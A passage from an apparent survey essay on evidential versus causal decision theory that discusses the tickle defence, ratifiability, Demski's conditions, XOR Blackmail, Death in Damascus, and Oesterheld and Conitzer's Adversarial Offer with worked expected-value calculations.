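In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells turned this observation into a general defence of EDT, known as the *tickle defence* after the tickle of desire that a smoker might feel. Real agents don't always feel a distinctive tickle, so the defence relies more broadly on their knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. If a lesion, or anything else in the past, makes an act more likely, it presumably does so by changing what the agent believes or wants. An agent who knows what she believes and wants has already taken that influence into account. The act then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so the evidential and counterfactual expectations agree.

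Eells originally also assumed that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its two effects. Once we know whether the cause is present, neither effect is further evidence about the other. In the smoking story, someone who already knew from a scan that she had the lesion would learn nothing about her cancer risk by finding that she smoked. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Elliott Sober later defended EDT without this assumption and argued that the theory's assumptions are not about the nature of causality.

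It is less clear that an agent will gain the self-knowledge she needs while making up her mind. Some philosophers have modelled deliberation as the agent repeatedly recalculating her expectations and adjusting how likely she is to choose each act. Critics of the tickle defence used such models to argue that the correlation between act and state can survive introspection. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger replies that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, the defence works for some deliberative processes, a proposal he calls modest.

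Richard Jeffrey's *ratifiability* uses a different piece of self-knowledge. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes that she has decided on it. To test an act a, she compares E(U | a, decided on a) with E(U | b, decided on a) for each alternative b. In doing so, she imagines that she might fail to carry out her decision.

In the smoking case, suppose that decisions are as good evidence of the lesion as acts are, and that carrying out a decision provides no further evidence. If she supposes she has decided to smoke, the probability of the lesion is 0.52 whether or not she then smokes, so smoking is worth −50.8 and abstaining −51.8. If she supposes she has decided to abstain, smoking is worth −6.5 and abstaining −7.5. Smoking is worth more on both suppositions, so she concludes, without noticing any urge, that it is the only ratifiable act.

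In Newcomb's problem, once the agent supposes she has made a particular decision, the probability that the million is there is the same whichever act she performs. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, whichever decision she supposes she has made. Only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so an evidential theory that uses Jeffrey's test agrees with causal decision theory.

An evidentialist might still conclude that she should decide to abstain from smoking, because people who decide to abstain expect −7.5 and people who decide to smoke expect −50.8. This treats the decision as another act to evaluate by its news value, which brings back the original correlation. Ratifiability blocks the comparison by holding one decision fixed at a time. The justification must be that an agent who already knows her decision learns nothing more from having made it.

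Ratifiability also requires some chance of a slip between decision and act, since otherwise E(U | not smoke, decided to smoke) is undefined. But slips can undermine the test, because if they are more common among people with the lesion, the act is again evidence of the lesion. Suppose that all 260 people with the urge decide not to smoke, but one in five of those with the lesion and one in twenty of those without it absent-mindedly light up anyway. Then 36 people with the lesion and 4 without it smoke by accident. For a woman who knows both her urge and her decision, the probability of the lesion is 0.9 if she smokes and about 0.65 if she doesn't.

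*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* makes this objection about two prisoners whose acts are correlated. Unless a prisoner believes that his slips depend only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation, no amount of knowledge about those will remove the correlation. A rational person should admit that he sometimes slips. Admitting this is usually harmless, and it would be harmless in the smoking case if people with and without the lesion slipped equally often. So the defence depends on an assumption about slips as well as on good introspection.

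### Agents who cannot see their own reasons

The tickle defence also requires very accurate introspection. Suppose the woman is 90% sure that she has the urge. The probability of the lesion is then about 0.68 if she smokes and 0.47 if she doesn't. If cancer has a utility of −100, this difference lowers the expected utility of smoking by 21 units, far more than the 1 unit she would gain from smoking, so EDT still recommends abstaining. At these stakes, she would have to be more than 99.6% sure of the urge for the two theories to agree.

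Abram Demski thinks that the usual smoking lesion problem is ill-posed, and he tries to repair it in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. His agents can't read their own source code, and each has two parts. One part holds the agent's beliefs about the world but has no information about what the agent wants. The other uses those beliefs and the agent's utility function to evaluate each act. If a lesion alters the utility function, the agent acts on the altered preferences without having information about them. Its choice is then evidence about what it wants, and so about whether it has the lesion.

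People are sometimes in a similar position, as when someone discovers how much she wanted a job by noticing that she has applied for it. Defenders of EDT can reply that an agent this ignorant of itself is not ideally rational. Defenders of CDT can answer that a decision theory ought to guide imperfect agents too. But Demski (2017), in *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, points out that when self-knowledge fails, CDT gives better results in some cases and EDT in others.

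### Price: treating the choice as independent of the past

Huw Price defended EDT without assuming that the agent notices an urge. He argued that a deliberating agent should treat her act as probabilistically independent of the past. While the woman is deciding, then, her probability of having the lesion is 0.2 whichever option she chooses, and her evidential expectations are −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, the same as the counterfactual expectations. The statistics about other smokers remain true, but from her point of view they don't apply to a choice she has yet to make.

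If deliberating agents must think this way, a follower of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz examines this requirement while discussing Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The argument Ahmed finds best starts from the claim that asking what one will do is the same as asking what one should do during deliberation. A gambling addict knows that she has often given in before. Her record is evidence that she will gamble tonight, but it gives her no reason to gamble. If the two questions are the same, the record is also irrelevant to what she will do.

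Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by her record. Schwarz doubts that the two questions are the same. When she starts deliberating, her beliefs about what she will do may rest partly on what she has done before. Even at the end, if she doesn't trust herself to be rational, she may expect to do something she thinks she shouldn't.

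Schwarz also thinks the gambler is irrelevant, because decision theory needs only hypotheses about the past. If a reliable predictor has forecast one-boxing, the agent will probably take one box. She can accept this connection without treating it as a reason to take one box. And if the forecast is evidence about her act, her act is also evidence about the forecast. To maintain that act and forecast are independent, Price has to deny both claims. In the smoking case, that means denying that a woman who learned she had the lesion should consider herself more likely to smoke. Neither Ahmed nor Schwarz is persuaded, and their objection seems strong for an agent who has good information about herself.

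In later work, Price keeps the link between causation and an agent's point of view but uses it differently. *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the letter would not be a bill. If saying it costs twopence, the case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, since the envelope's contents are already fixed.

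Price and Liu ask a follower of CDT how she knows that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the absence of bills. She may appeal to a rule such as "causes never come after their effects", but then she has to explain why a rule about time should always determine what it is rational to do. Or she may say that causes are whatever it makes sense to use as means to an end. Then she has to decide whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can decide what it causes, so she can't use CDT to decide whether it is rational. Price and Liu prefer this second understanding of causation, which makes CDT agree with EDT in Newcomb cases or, if "cause" is used slightly differently, gives EDT priority.

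The tickle defence brings EDT's advice closer to CDT's, whereas Price and Liu bring CDT's closer to EDT's. The smoking lesion fits their approach reasonably well. If people decided whether to smoke by tossing a coin, smokers would have the lesion no more often than anyone else, so smoking would not be a way to influence the lesion. In Dummett's example, by contrast, the correlation persists when the man repeatedly says "Click!" on purpose, and he still gets no bills.

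### Leaving well alone

Vassend thinks that defenders of EDT who appeal to tickles or ratifiability are in effect conditioning on *confounders*, variables that create a misleading correlation between act and outcome. He argues that this method doesn't always reproduce causal reasoning, and he gives an example without predictors or lesions. A computer works most of the time and its owner knows nothing about repairs, so she should leave it alone. Vassend says she reaches this conclusion because she believes that leaving it alone won't change its chance of working and that tampering with it will lower that chance.

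One simple machine of this kind works if two hidden switches match. Each switch is up half the time, and a link between them makes them match 90% of the time. The owner can leave the machine alone, force one switch up or force it down. Forcing the switch either way breaks the link, so the switches then match only half the time. On the causal account, the probability that the machine works is therefore 0.9 if the owner leaves it alone and 0.5 if the owner forces the switch.

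On the evidential account, her overall probability that the machine works must be a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. Suppose she gives probability 0.1 to each kind of tampering and 0.8 to leaving the machine alone. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Given that she leaves it alone, the probability rises to 0.9, so doing nothing is evidence that the machine works. Conditioning on confounders can't remove this evidence, because there aren't any.

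Vassend claims to prove that no follower of EDT can hold both beliefs, whether or not she has probabilities for her own acts. He requires only that her opinions be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to the acts. But his proof works only if she gives tampering some chance. If she is certain that she will leave the machine alone, the 0.9 gets all the weight in the average, and both beliefs are true. This requires probabilities conditional on an act of probability zero, which Vassend's setup allows by treating conditional probability as basic.

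Even for her, EDT gives the right advice, since 0.9 is better than 0.5. Vassend objects that she can't set her overall probability by the machine's past record. A defender of EDT could reply that she compiled the record while leaving the machine alone, so it measures the probability that the machine works given that she leaves it alone. Vassend would say that this reply uses causal reasoning to choose a conditional probability. If defenders of EDT may do that freely, they can also stipulate that P(cancer | smoke) equals P(cancer | do(smoke)), which would leave nothing to dispute.

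*Egan and Agents* comes close to such a stipulation. It proposes that when a test shows EDT would mislead the agent, she should use "fictive" conditional credences, set equal to one another, in the evidential formula. This gives the causal answer to the smoking lesion, but that answer no longer comes from the agent's self-knowledge.

### Demski's four conditions

Demski's result states exactly what self-knowledge has to accomplish. He was looking for a way to do without counterfactuals where possible, because they have so many free parameters that they can justify almost any answer one finds intuitive. He represents a decision problem as a *Bayes net*, a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables that directly affect its probability. One variable is the agent's act. Another is its *mixed strategy*, the set of probabilities with which it selects its acts, such as smoking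 with probability 0.99 and abstaining with probability 0.01. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* (2018), he lists four conditions under which CDT and EDT agree:

- The causal arrows and the agent's probabilities fit together in one Bayes net.
- Every act has at least some minimal probability.
- The agent knows its own mixed strategy.
- Nothing except the mixed strategy directly influences the act.

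To compute a counterfactual expectation, one deletes the arrows leading into the act and then sets the act to a. To compute an evidential expectation, one leaves the arrows in place and conditions on a. The results can differ only if the act is evidence about its own causes. Under Demski's conditions, the act has only one direct cause, the mixed strategy D, and the agent already knows what that is. For any event X, therefore,

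P(X | a, D) = P(X | do(a), D)

The expectations are then equal too. The lesion may well have influenced the agent's choice of strategy. But if the agent smokes or abstains according to a random number independent of the lesion, its act gives it no information about the lesion beyond what it already knew from the strategy. The random number serves the same purpose as Jeffrey's slip between decision and act, without the risk that people with the lesion slip more often.

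Requiring probabilities and causal structure to agree ensures that both theories face the same problem. Without this requirement, one could give a follower of CDT a diagram in which smoking is harmless, give a follower of EDT statistics that don't fit the diagram, and blame EDT for the result. Demski admits that agents with limited reasoning power will have inconsistent beliefs, and that CDT and EDT might differ in just those cases. He sets those cases aside because he doesn't think it makes sense to judge a theory on an inconsistent problem.

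Exploration keeps P(a) above zero so that EDT's conditional expectations exist. An argument that relies on exploration is weak against anyone who prefers CDT because it doesn't need exploration, and in 2018 Demski replaced the condition with limits. He drew on Jessica Taylor's proposal to define the probability conditional on an act the agent never takes as its limit as exploration goes to zero. A commenter observed that this guarantees a value, but that the value may not describe sane behaviour because it still depends on what happens in very rare cases. Daniel Kokotajlo made a related objection to exploration itself. Other people may forgive a betrayal they know was random, so an exploring agent could conclude that betraying them is safe.

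Requiring the agent to know its mixed strategy is a form of ratifiability, meaning that the strategy must still be acceptable once the agent knows it will follow that strategy. Demski compares this to an equilibrium in game theory. His original argument did not show that such an equilibrium always exists, and if none did, the result would be vacuous. He credits Taylor's work with showing that an agent can have this degree of self-knowledge.

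Demski considers the fourth condition, which he calls *implementability*, the shakiest. It rules out anything that affects or tracks the outcome of the agent's random choice except through the strategy. If some other variable appears to influence the act, he suggests usually reversing the arrow and treating that variable as an effect of the act. He reasons that an agent learns what its acts cause by trying them. If a variable always changes along with the act, however the agent randomises, every experiment will be evidence that the act controls it.

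This can lead to odd conclusions about causes. One reader asked Demski about two copies of a deterministic program, far apart and given the same information. Their outputs are perfectly correlated, but neither can be an effect of the other. Demski replied that by CDT he meant a version whose counterfactuals can follow logic as well as physics, and that an agent should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy in this logical sense. If CDT is defined this broadly, we can learn little from its agreement with EDT about the physical causation that most defenders of CDT have in mind.

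When all four conditions hold, EDT no longer recommends some of the choices it is best known for. An agent that knows its own strategy has no reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor also knows the strategy but can't foresee the random number. For the same reason, it doesn't cooperate with a similar agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Demski was willing to accept this. He thought any problem in which CDT and EDT still disagreed would have to stop the agent from running proper experiments, and would therefore be unfair.

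### XOR Blackmail

He became less confident after considering *XOR Blackmail*. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster costing $1,000,000 has struck an agent's house. A blackmailer knows whether it has, and can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. This "exclusive or" (XOR) gives the problem its name. The agent knows the rule, and a letter arrives.

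If the agent pays, the disaster can't have happened, because both statements would then be true and there would be no letter. If it refuses, the disaster must have happened. The evidential expected values are therefore −1,000 for paying and −1,000,000 for refusing, so a follower of EDT pays. But paying can't affect whether the disaster happened, so a follower of CDT keeps the $1,000.

Knowing its own strategy doesn't change the evidential agent's reasoning. Imagine 10,000 agents that refuse with probability 0.99 and pay with probability 0.01, using random numbers that the blackmailer can foresee:

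| | Would refuse | Would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 99 (letter) | 1 (no letter) |
| No disaster | 9,801 (no letter) | 99 (letter) |

Across all 10,000 agents, the random number is unrelated to whether an agent suffers a disaster, which happens to 1% of each group. Among the 198 agents that receive a letter, however, the two are perfectly correlated. All 99 that refuse have had a disaster, and none of the 99 that pay has. An agent with a letter should therefore still regard paying as conclusive evidence that its house is safe, even if it knows its strategy and knows that its random number determines whether it pays.

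The randomising step doesn't separate the act from everything outside the agent's control as intended, because its result helps determine whether the letter arrives. Among the cases where the agent reads the letter, the result is correlated with the disaster. In the causal diagram that Demski eventually settled on, a variable for what the agent would do on seeing the letter influences both the letter and the payment. The strategy is therefore no longer the act's only direct cause, and implementability fails. For agents with letters, the counterfactual expectations are −501,000 for paying and −500,000 for refusing, because half of them have had a disaster and paying doesn't affect it.

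If the blackmailer could foresee the strategy but not the random number, the smoking lesion reasoning would work again. Agents known to refuse almost always would receive letters only after disasters, and an agent that paid by chance would learn only that it had lost another $1,000. The result fails because the blackmailer forecasts the random number perfectly, yet Demski couldn't find anything unfair about that. The disaster seems clearly outside the agent's control, however the experiments turn out.

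One could still make the theories agree by reversing the arrow and counting the disaster as an effect of the payment. A follower of CDT would then pay as well. But agents that always pay suffer as many disasters as agents that always refuse, and they also pay $1,000 in the 99% of cases where there is no disaster. They lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for agents that refuse.

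## Choices that undermine themselves: Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes whatever it expects itself to do. But in *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularised, whichever act the agent expects to perform, the other one looks better.

A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted which city she will be in, and he will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, a journey that costs $1,000 in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). For simpler arithmetic, let survival be worth 100 and the journey cost 10, and suppose Death's predictions are never wrong.

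| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 100 |
| Go | 90 | −10 |

Death will be wherever she is, so the evidential expectations are 0 for staying and −10 for going. A follower of EDT stays, since the journey would leave her 10 worse off without helping her escape Death.

For the counterfactual expectations, let p be her probability of going. She trusts Death's prediction, so p is also her probability that he is in Aleppo:

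E(U | do(stay)) = 100p

E(U | do(go)) = 90(1 − p) − 10p = 90 − 100p

| p | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 65 |
| 0.45 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | −10 |

Going looks better by 90 if she is sure she will stay, and staying looks better by 110 if she is sure she will go. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that a causal agent who expects to stay, and therefore wants to go, acts as if Death could predict everything about the agent except this final decision.

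### Deliberating until the acts balance

Her probability of going should change as she thinks. If she notices that going looks better, and knows that she responds to reasons, she should become more confident that she will go. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a series of such revisions.

Suppose she raises p by 0.001 for every unit by which going looks better than staying, and lowers it at the same rate when staying looks better. If she starts at p = 0.2, going is worth 70 and staying 20, so p rises to 0.25. The difference is then 40, so p rises to 0.29, and then to 0.322. Each revision covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.45, where the acts are equally good and she has no reason to change p again. She also ends up at 0.45 if she starts by expecting to go. But the revisions have to be small. If she started at 0.2 and changed p by 0.01 per unit, she would alternate between 0.7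 and 0.2 forever.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both used this picture to defend causal decision theory. In a 2012 paper on regret and instability, Joyce argued that an agent should act on its expectations only once they reflect all the relevant, freely available evidence, including what it has learned about its own inclinations by deliberating. A woman who left for Aleppo because she initially expected to stay in Damascus would have acted too soon. Once she has taken all the evidence into account, she is at the balance point, and CDT allows her to pick either city.

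Schwarz goes further in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, suggesting that the main task of a decision theory is to recommend a state of mind. This is usually a decision to do something, but in unstable problems it is a state of indecision. In his example, which comes from Andy Egan, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead unless he is one himself, and he believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Doing nothing is worth 0, while pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. At first he is confident that he isn't one, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. But as he becomes inclined to press, he loses that confidence. The two options have equal expected value when his probability of pressing is 10%, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

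Ahmed argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that CDT still implies that the man should press the button. Suppose there is a second button that does the same thing for a small fee, and that pressing it is no evidence of being a psychopath. Everyone agrees that pressing this second button is better than doing nothing. If the man had to press one button or the other, CDT would imply that he should press the original and save the fee. So the original button seems to be better than the second, and therefore better than doing nothing.

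Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the original button depends on the alternatives. If the man must choose between the buttons, he becomes confident that he will press the original and is therefore a psychopath, so pressing it is worth −90. If he can instead do nothing, his probability of pressing settles at 10%, and pressing is worth 0. Ahmed's comparison would work only if the man's beliefs about himself stayed fixed when his options changed. The reply seems right to me only in the sense that any causal theorist who takes self-knowledge seriously has to make it. Its drawback is that, in such a theory, one cannot say how good an act is without knowing the other options.

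Ahmed also objects that the balance point leaves too little for the agent to do. In Egan's case the man finds the two acts equally attractive, yet he is supposed to be 90% confident that he will do nothing. Ahmed asks how he could be that confident unless he has given up his agency. Schwarz compares the man to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay. The donkey can settle on one stack and then be confident of eating it while still finding both equally good. This shows that indifference and confidence can go together, but the donkey is confident because it has decided. The man can't decide on either act without making the other look better.

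Schwarz's other suggestion fits the case more closely. On this view, the agent can't rationally settle on either act, so a mental process that doesn't respond to reasons selects one, and the agent controls only the probabilities. Arntzenius seems to have understood indecision more simply, as uncertainty about what one will do. On either view, the woman in Damascus can't stay at p = 0.45 forever. Tomorrow she will be in one city or the other, and as soon as she knows which, she will wish she had chosen differently.

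How well she does depends on what Death can foresee. If he can foresee only that she will be undecided, and chooses Aleppo with probability 0.45 by a separate random draw, each city really is worth 45 to her. If he can foresee where she will end up, she always dies and averages 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × (−10) = −4.5, even though each act has a counterfactual expectation of 45 when she acts. Deliberating to the balance point therefore makes her expectations equal but not necessarily accurate.

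A coin that Death can't predict would help her. Wherever he waits, tossing it gives her an even chance of avoiding him and an even chance of having to make the journey, so it is worth 50 − 5 = 45. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) works through a version with such a coin, in which EDT recommends using it. A causal agent never strictly prefers the coin, because its value is the average of the values of staying and going, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

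The case also limits the tickle defence, which is meant to make EDT and CDT agree once an agent knows its own inclinations. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Huttegger's version of that defence, which uses Skyrms's model of deliberation. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation leads to the same conclusion whatever one assumes about how the agent's inclination changes. In Death in Damascus the conclusion depends on those assumptions, and the two theories agree only under more questionable ones.

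### The Adversarial Offer

The woman in Damascus has no good options, so her case is weak evidence against any theory. Newcomb's problem has a similar limitation, because followers of CDT win less than followers of EDT but don't lose money. A follower of CDT who expected the opaque box to be empty would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal agent could avoid any loss but chooses an option that loses money.

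In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each. A buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee. His net gains are:

| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
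|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If he buys a box, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average and costs him $1. His expected payoff conditional on buying either box is therefore −$0.25, so a follower of EDT buys neither.

A follower of CDT uses the probability that the money is already in the box, without conditioning on buying it. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, and the same is true of box 2, so:

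Expected contents of box 1 = 3(p₀ + p₂)

Expected contents of box 2 = 3(p₀ + p₁)

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the two values add up to 3(1 + p₀), which is at least $3. So at least one box must be worth $1.50 or more to him. Buying that box has a counterfactual expectation of at least 50 cents net of the price, which is better than buying nothing.

Once he has paid, the buyer knows which box he bought. Like the seller, he thinks it is empty with probability 0.75, and he would happily have his dollar back. The seller doesn't need a particular decision theory to expect a profit, and she doesn't need to know more than the buyer does. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to her closed. This answers the objection that a bookmaker with inside information can't prove anything about the buyer's rationality.

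### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday's choice

An expected loss is not a Dutch book, since a lucky buyer comes out $2 ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer first consider letting the buyer return the box for a small fee. He would want to return it, but if he foresaw this, he might not buy a box in the first place. They therefore put the extra choice before the offer instead of after it.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is due to face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel it for 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay to cancel, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

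On Monday the buyer predicts his own choice on Tuesday as he would predict anyone else's. He knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box, and that whichever one he buys will probably be empty. He expects to lose 25 cents if he doesn't pay, so he pays the 20. He has lost 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused on both days and lost nothing.

This Dutch book doesn't include a bet on the buyer's own act, so it avoids the difficulty of finding a fair price for one. It does rely on self-knowledge, because a buyer who didn't foresee on Monday that he would buy a box on Tuesday would have no reason to pay. Even Levi allows an agent to predict tomorrow's choice, although he would deny that the buyer has probabilities on Tuesday for the boxes' contents if they are tied to the choice the buyer is then making. The fault seems to lie in what the buyer does on Tuesday, since someone who followed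 EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT the next day would also pay the 20 cents.

A defender of CDT can point out that other theories also give different advice at different times. Before a predictor scans her brain, a causal agent would pay to commit herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but afterwards she takes both. EDT's advice changes in the same way if both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that these changes may be harmless, because in between the causal agent loses her influence over the prediction, or the evidential agent sees the money. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction is already fixed on Monday. The buyer's view changes only because the choice is his present one on Tuesday, and CDT doesn't let him use his present choice as evidence.

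### Randomising and other escapes

The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time, which matters because some causal theorists may doubt that anyone could predict them that well. A causal buyer always takes one of the boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any improvement on guessing is enough if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box is worth $1.05 or more by the causal calculation, but the box he buys is worth only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945. As evidence that people are this predictable, Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

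A buyer with a truly unpredictable coin could use it to choose the box. The seller would then be right only half the time, and the buyer would gain 50 cents on average. But CDT doesn't require him to use the coin, for the same reason that it doesn't require the woman in Damascus to use hers. At best, he is indifferent between using the coin and picking a box himself. If he breaks ties in a predictable way, such as by alphabetical order, he still follows CDT and still loses money on average.

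The seller could also discourage the buyer from tossing the coin by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that he will. This doesn't guarantee her a profit, since a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty will keep his dollar. So Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can see whether he tosses the coin and removes the money if he does. Tossing it then causes him to lose about a dollar, so no causal buyer will toss it, and without the coin he faces the original problem again. They add that more complicated versions exist in which nobody watches him choose.

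This answer works against the claim that a coin makes causal agents safe everywhere. It works less well against a buyer who has an unpredictable coin and faces a seller who ignores it, because CDT then permits the profitable choice, though it doesn't require it.

Ratifiability would require the buyer to toss a coin, but only when one is available. Without a coin, no option still looks best once he supposes he has chosen it. If he supposes he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he supposes he will buy nothing, both boxes probably contain $3, so buying one looks better. Using an unpredictable coin to give each box an even chance is ratifiable, unless the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. In that case, expecting to toss the coin makes him want to keep his money, and expecting to keep his money makes him want to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory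 that also advises agents who expect others to predict them, such as a computer program whose source code the seller has read.

They consider two ways of changing CDT itself. One is to have the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying to cancel, so he would never pay, and he escapes the Dutch book. If there is no Monday choice, though, the rule changes nothing and he still expects to lose 25 cents. The rule also makes his choices depend on trivial earlier ones. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he must follow the plan he would have chosen on Thursday, he takes one box, although without the peppermint decision he would have taken both.

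The other change is to let him have several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. If box 1 is probably empty according to one distribution and box 2 according to another, both purchases look bad and he buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem this buyer still takes both boxes. He gives up the principle that a rational agent should accept at least one of two complementary bets, where one wins whenever the other loses. Agents with a single probability distribution satisfy that principle, and doing so loses them money in the Adversarial Offer.

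### Which probabilities the buyer should use

Schwarz objects in *More troublesome sequential choices* that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer evaluate the boxes with the probabilities he had before he deliberated. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an act must have the highest expectation at the time of choice, when the buyer knows what he is about to do. Buying box 1 fails this test because, once he is about to buy it, box 2 has the higher expectation. Buying box 2 and buying nothing also fail, so he should remain undecided.

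If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average. He therefore has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz says the problem has no equilibrium, because no decision is stable and neither is indecision. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, and it would avoid the loss. But he can also understand the view that no option is rationally required or forbidden here. A buyer who expects to take a box would then be right to pay the 20 cents, much as someone might pay to keep himself out of a casino. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be, since CDT never recommended buying the box.

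He is right that CDT doesn't have to endorse buying any particular box. But the calculation that one box must be worth at least $1.50 works for any probabilities the buyer might have, before or after deliberating. Deliberation can change which box looks worth buying, but at every stage some box looks at least 50 cents better than nothing. If buying nothing is still the best choice against a seller who can foresee the buyer's act, the reason must be something other than the buyer's counterfactual expectations. The obvious reason is that any box he buys will probably be empty, which is the evidential calculation.

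In the part of Schwarz's reply where the buyer profits, the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude that case from their main example by assuming that the buyer can't randomise unpredictably. With the seller they describe, an evenly undecided buyer who is sure that he will buy one of the boxes values each at $1.50, but he still loses 25 cents on average. Similarly, the woman in Damascus expects 45 from each city and gets −4.5.

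Schwarz finds an example by Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the order A, B, C, A. A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. She put nothing in the box the agent would end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If it intends to keep A, then A is probably empty and B contains $100. If it intends to swap, A probably contains the debt and B is empty. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so a causal agent pays $60 to swap, and it doesn't change its mind when it learns that it will swap. It ends up with an empty box and has lost $60. An agent that follows EDT keeps A and breaks even.

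The decision to swap is stable, so Schwarz can't object here that the agent relied on outdated probabilities. He replies instead that the set-up favours followers of EDT, as Newcomb's problem does. The predictor put a debt in the causal agent's box and nothing in the evidential agent's, so the causal agent was right to pay to get rid of it. But Schwarz accepts that taking A and then swapping is $60 worse than taking B and keeping it, whatever the boxes contain. He also thinks no choice in the first stage is stable, which leaves CDT without advice about how to begin.

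### Ahmed's button and the bet on the prediction

In chapter 8 of his book, Ahmed describes a sure loss that doesn't depend on an unstable choice. An agent may press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs $1 if a predictor foresaw it and wins $1 if she did not. After choosing, but before learning the result, the agent may bet that the prediction was accurate, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The agent is highly confident that it was. As Schwarz sets out the case, the four possible plans have these results:

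| | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

When the time comes, the agent should accept the bet, because it trusts the predictor. If it knows this in advance, it compares pressing, which loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was, with not pressing. Let c be its probability that the predictor foresaw pressing. Not pressing is worth 0.50 − 2c dollars, which is less than −0.50 whenever c is above 0.5. Ahmed concludes that a causal agent with c above 0.5 presses, bets and loses 50 cents for certain, although it could have done nothing and lost nothing. He calls this a diachronic Dutch book, one that a bookmaker completes over time.

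Schwarz answers by asking when the agent has that probability. If the agent starts with it, say at 0.7, deliberation should change it, since c depends on what the agent expects to do. Three states are stable: the agent is sure it will press and expects to lose 50 cents, it is sure it won't press and expects to gain 50 cents, or it is evenly undecided and expects to break even. Schwarz thinks a rational agent should reach the best of these, so it should not press the button, whatever probability it started with.

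This avoids the loss, but only by adding to CDT. A more permissive version that accepts any stable state would allow the agent to press. Once the agent is certain of performing an act, the act's evidential and counterfactual expectations agree, so ranking stable decisions by their expectations brings back the evidential comparison, though only among acts that have already passed a causal test. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't pass, so an agent following Schwarz's rule still takes both.

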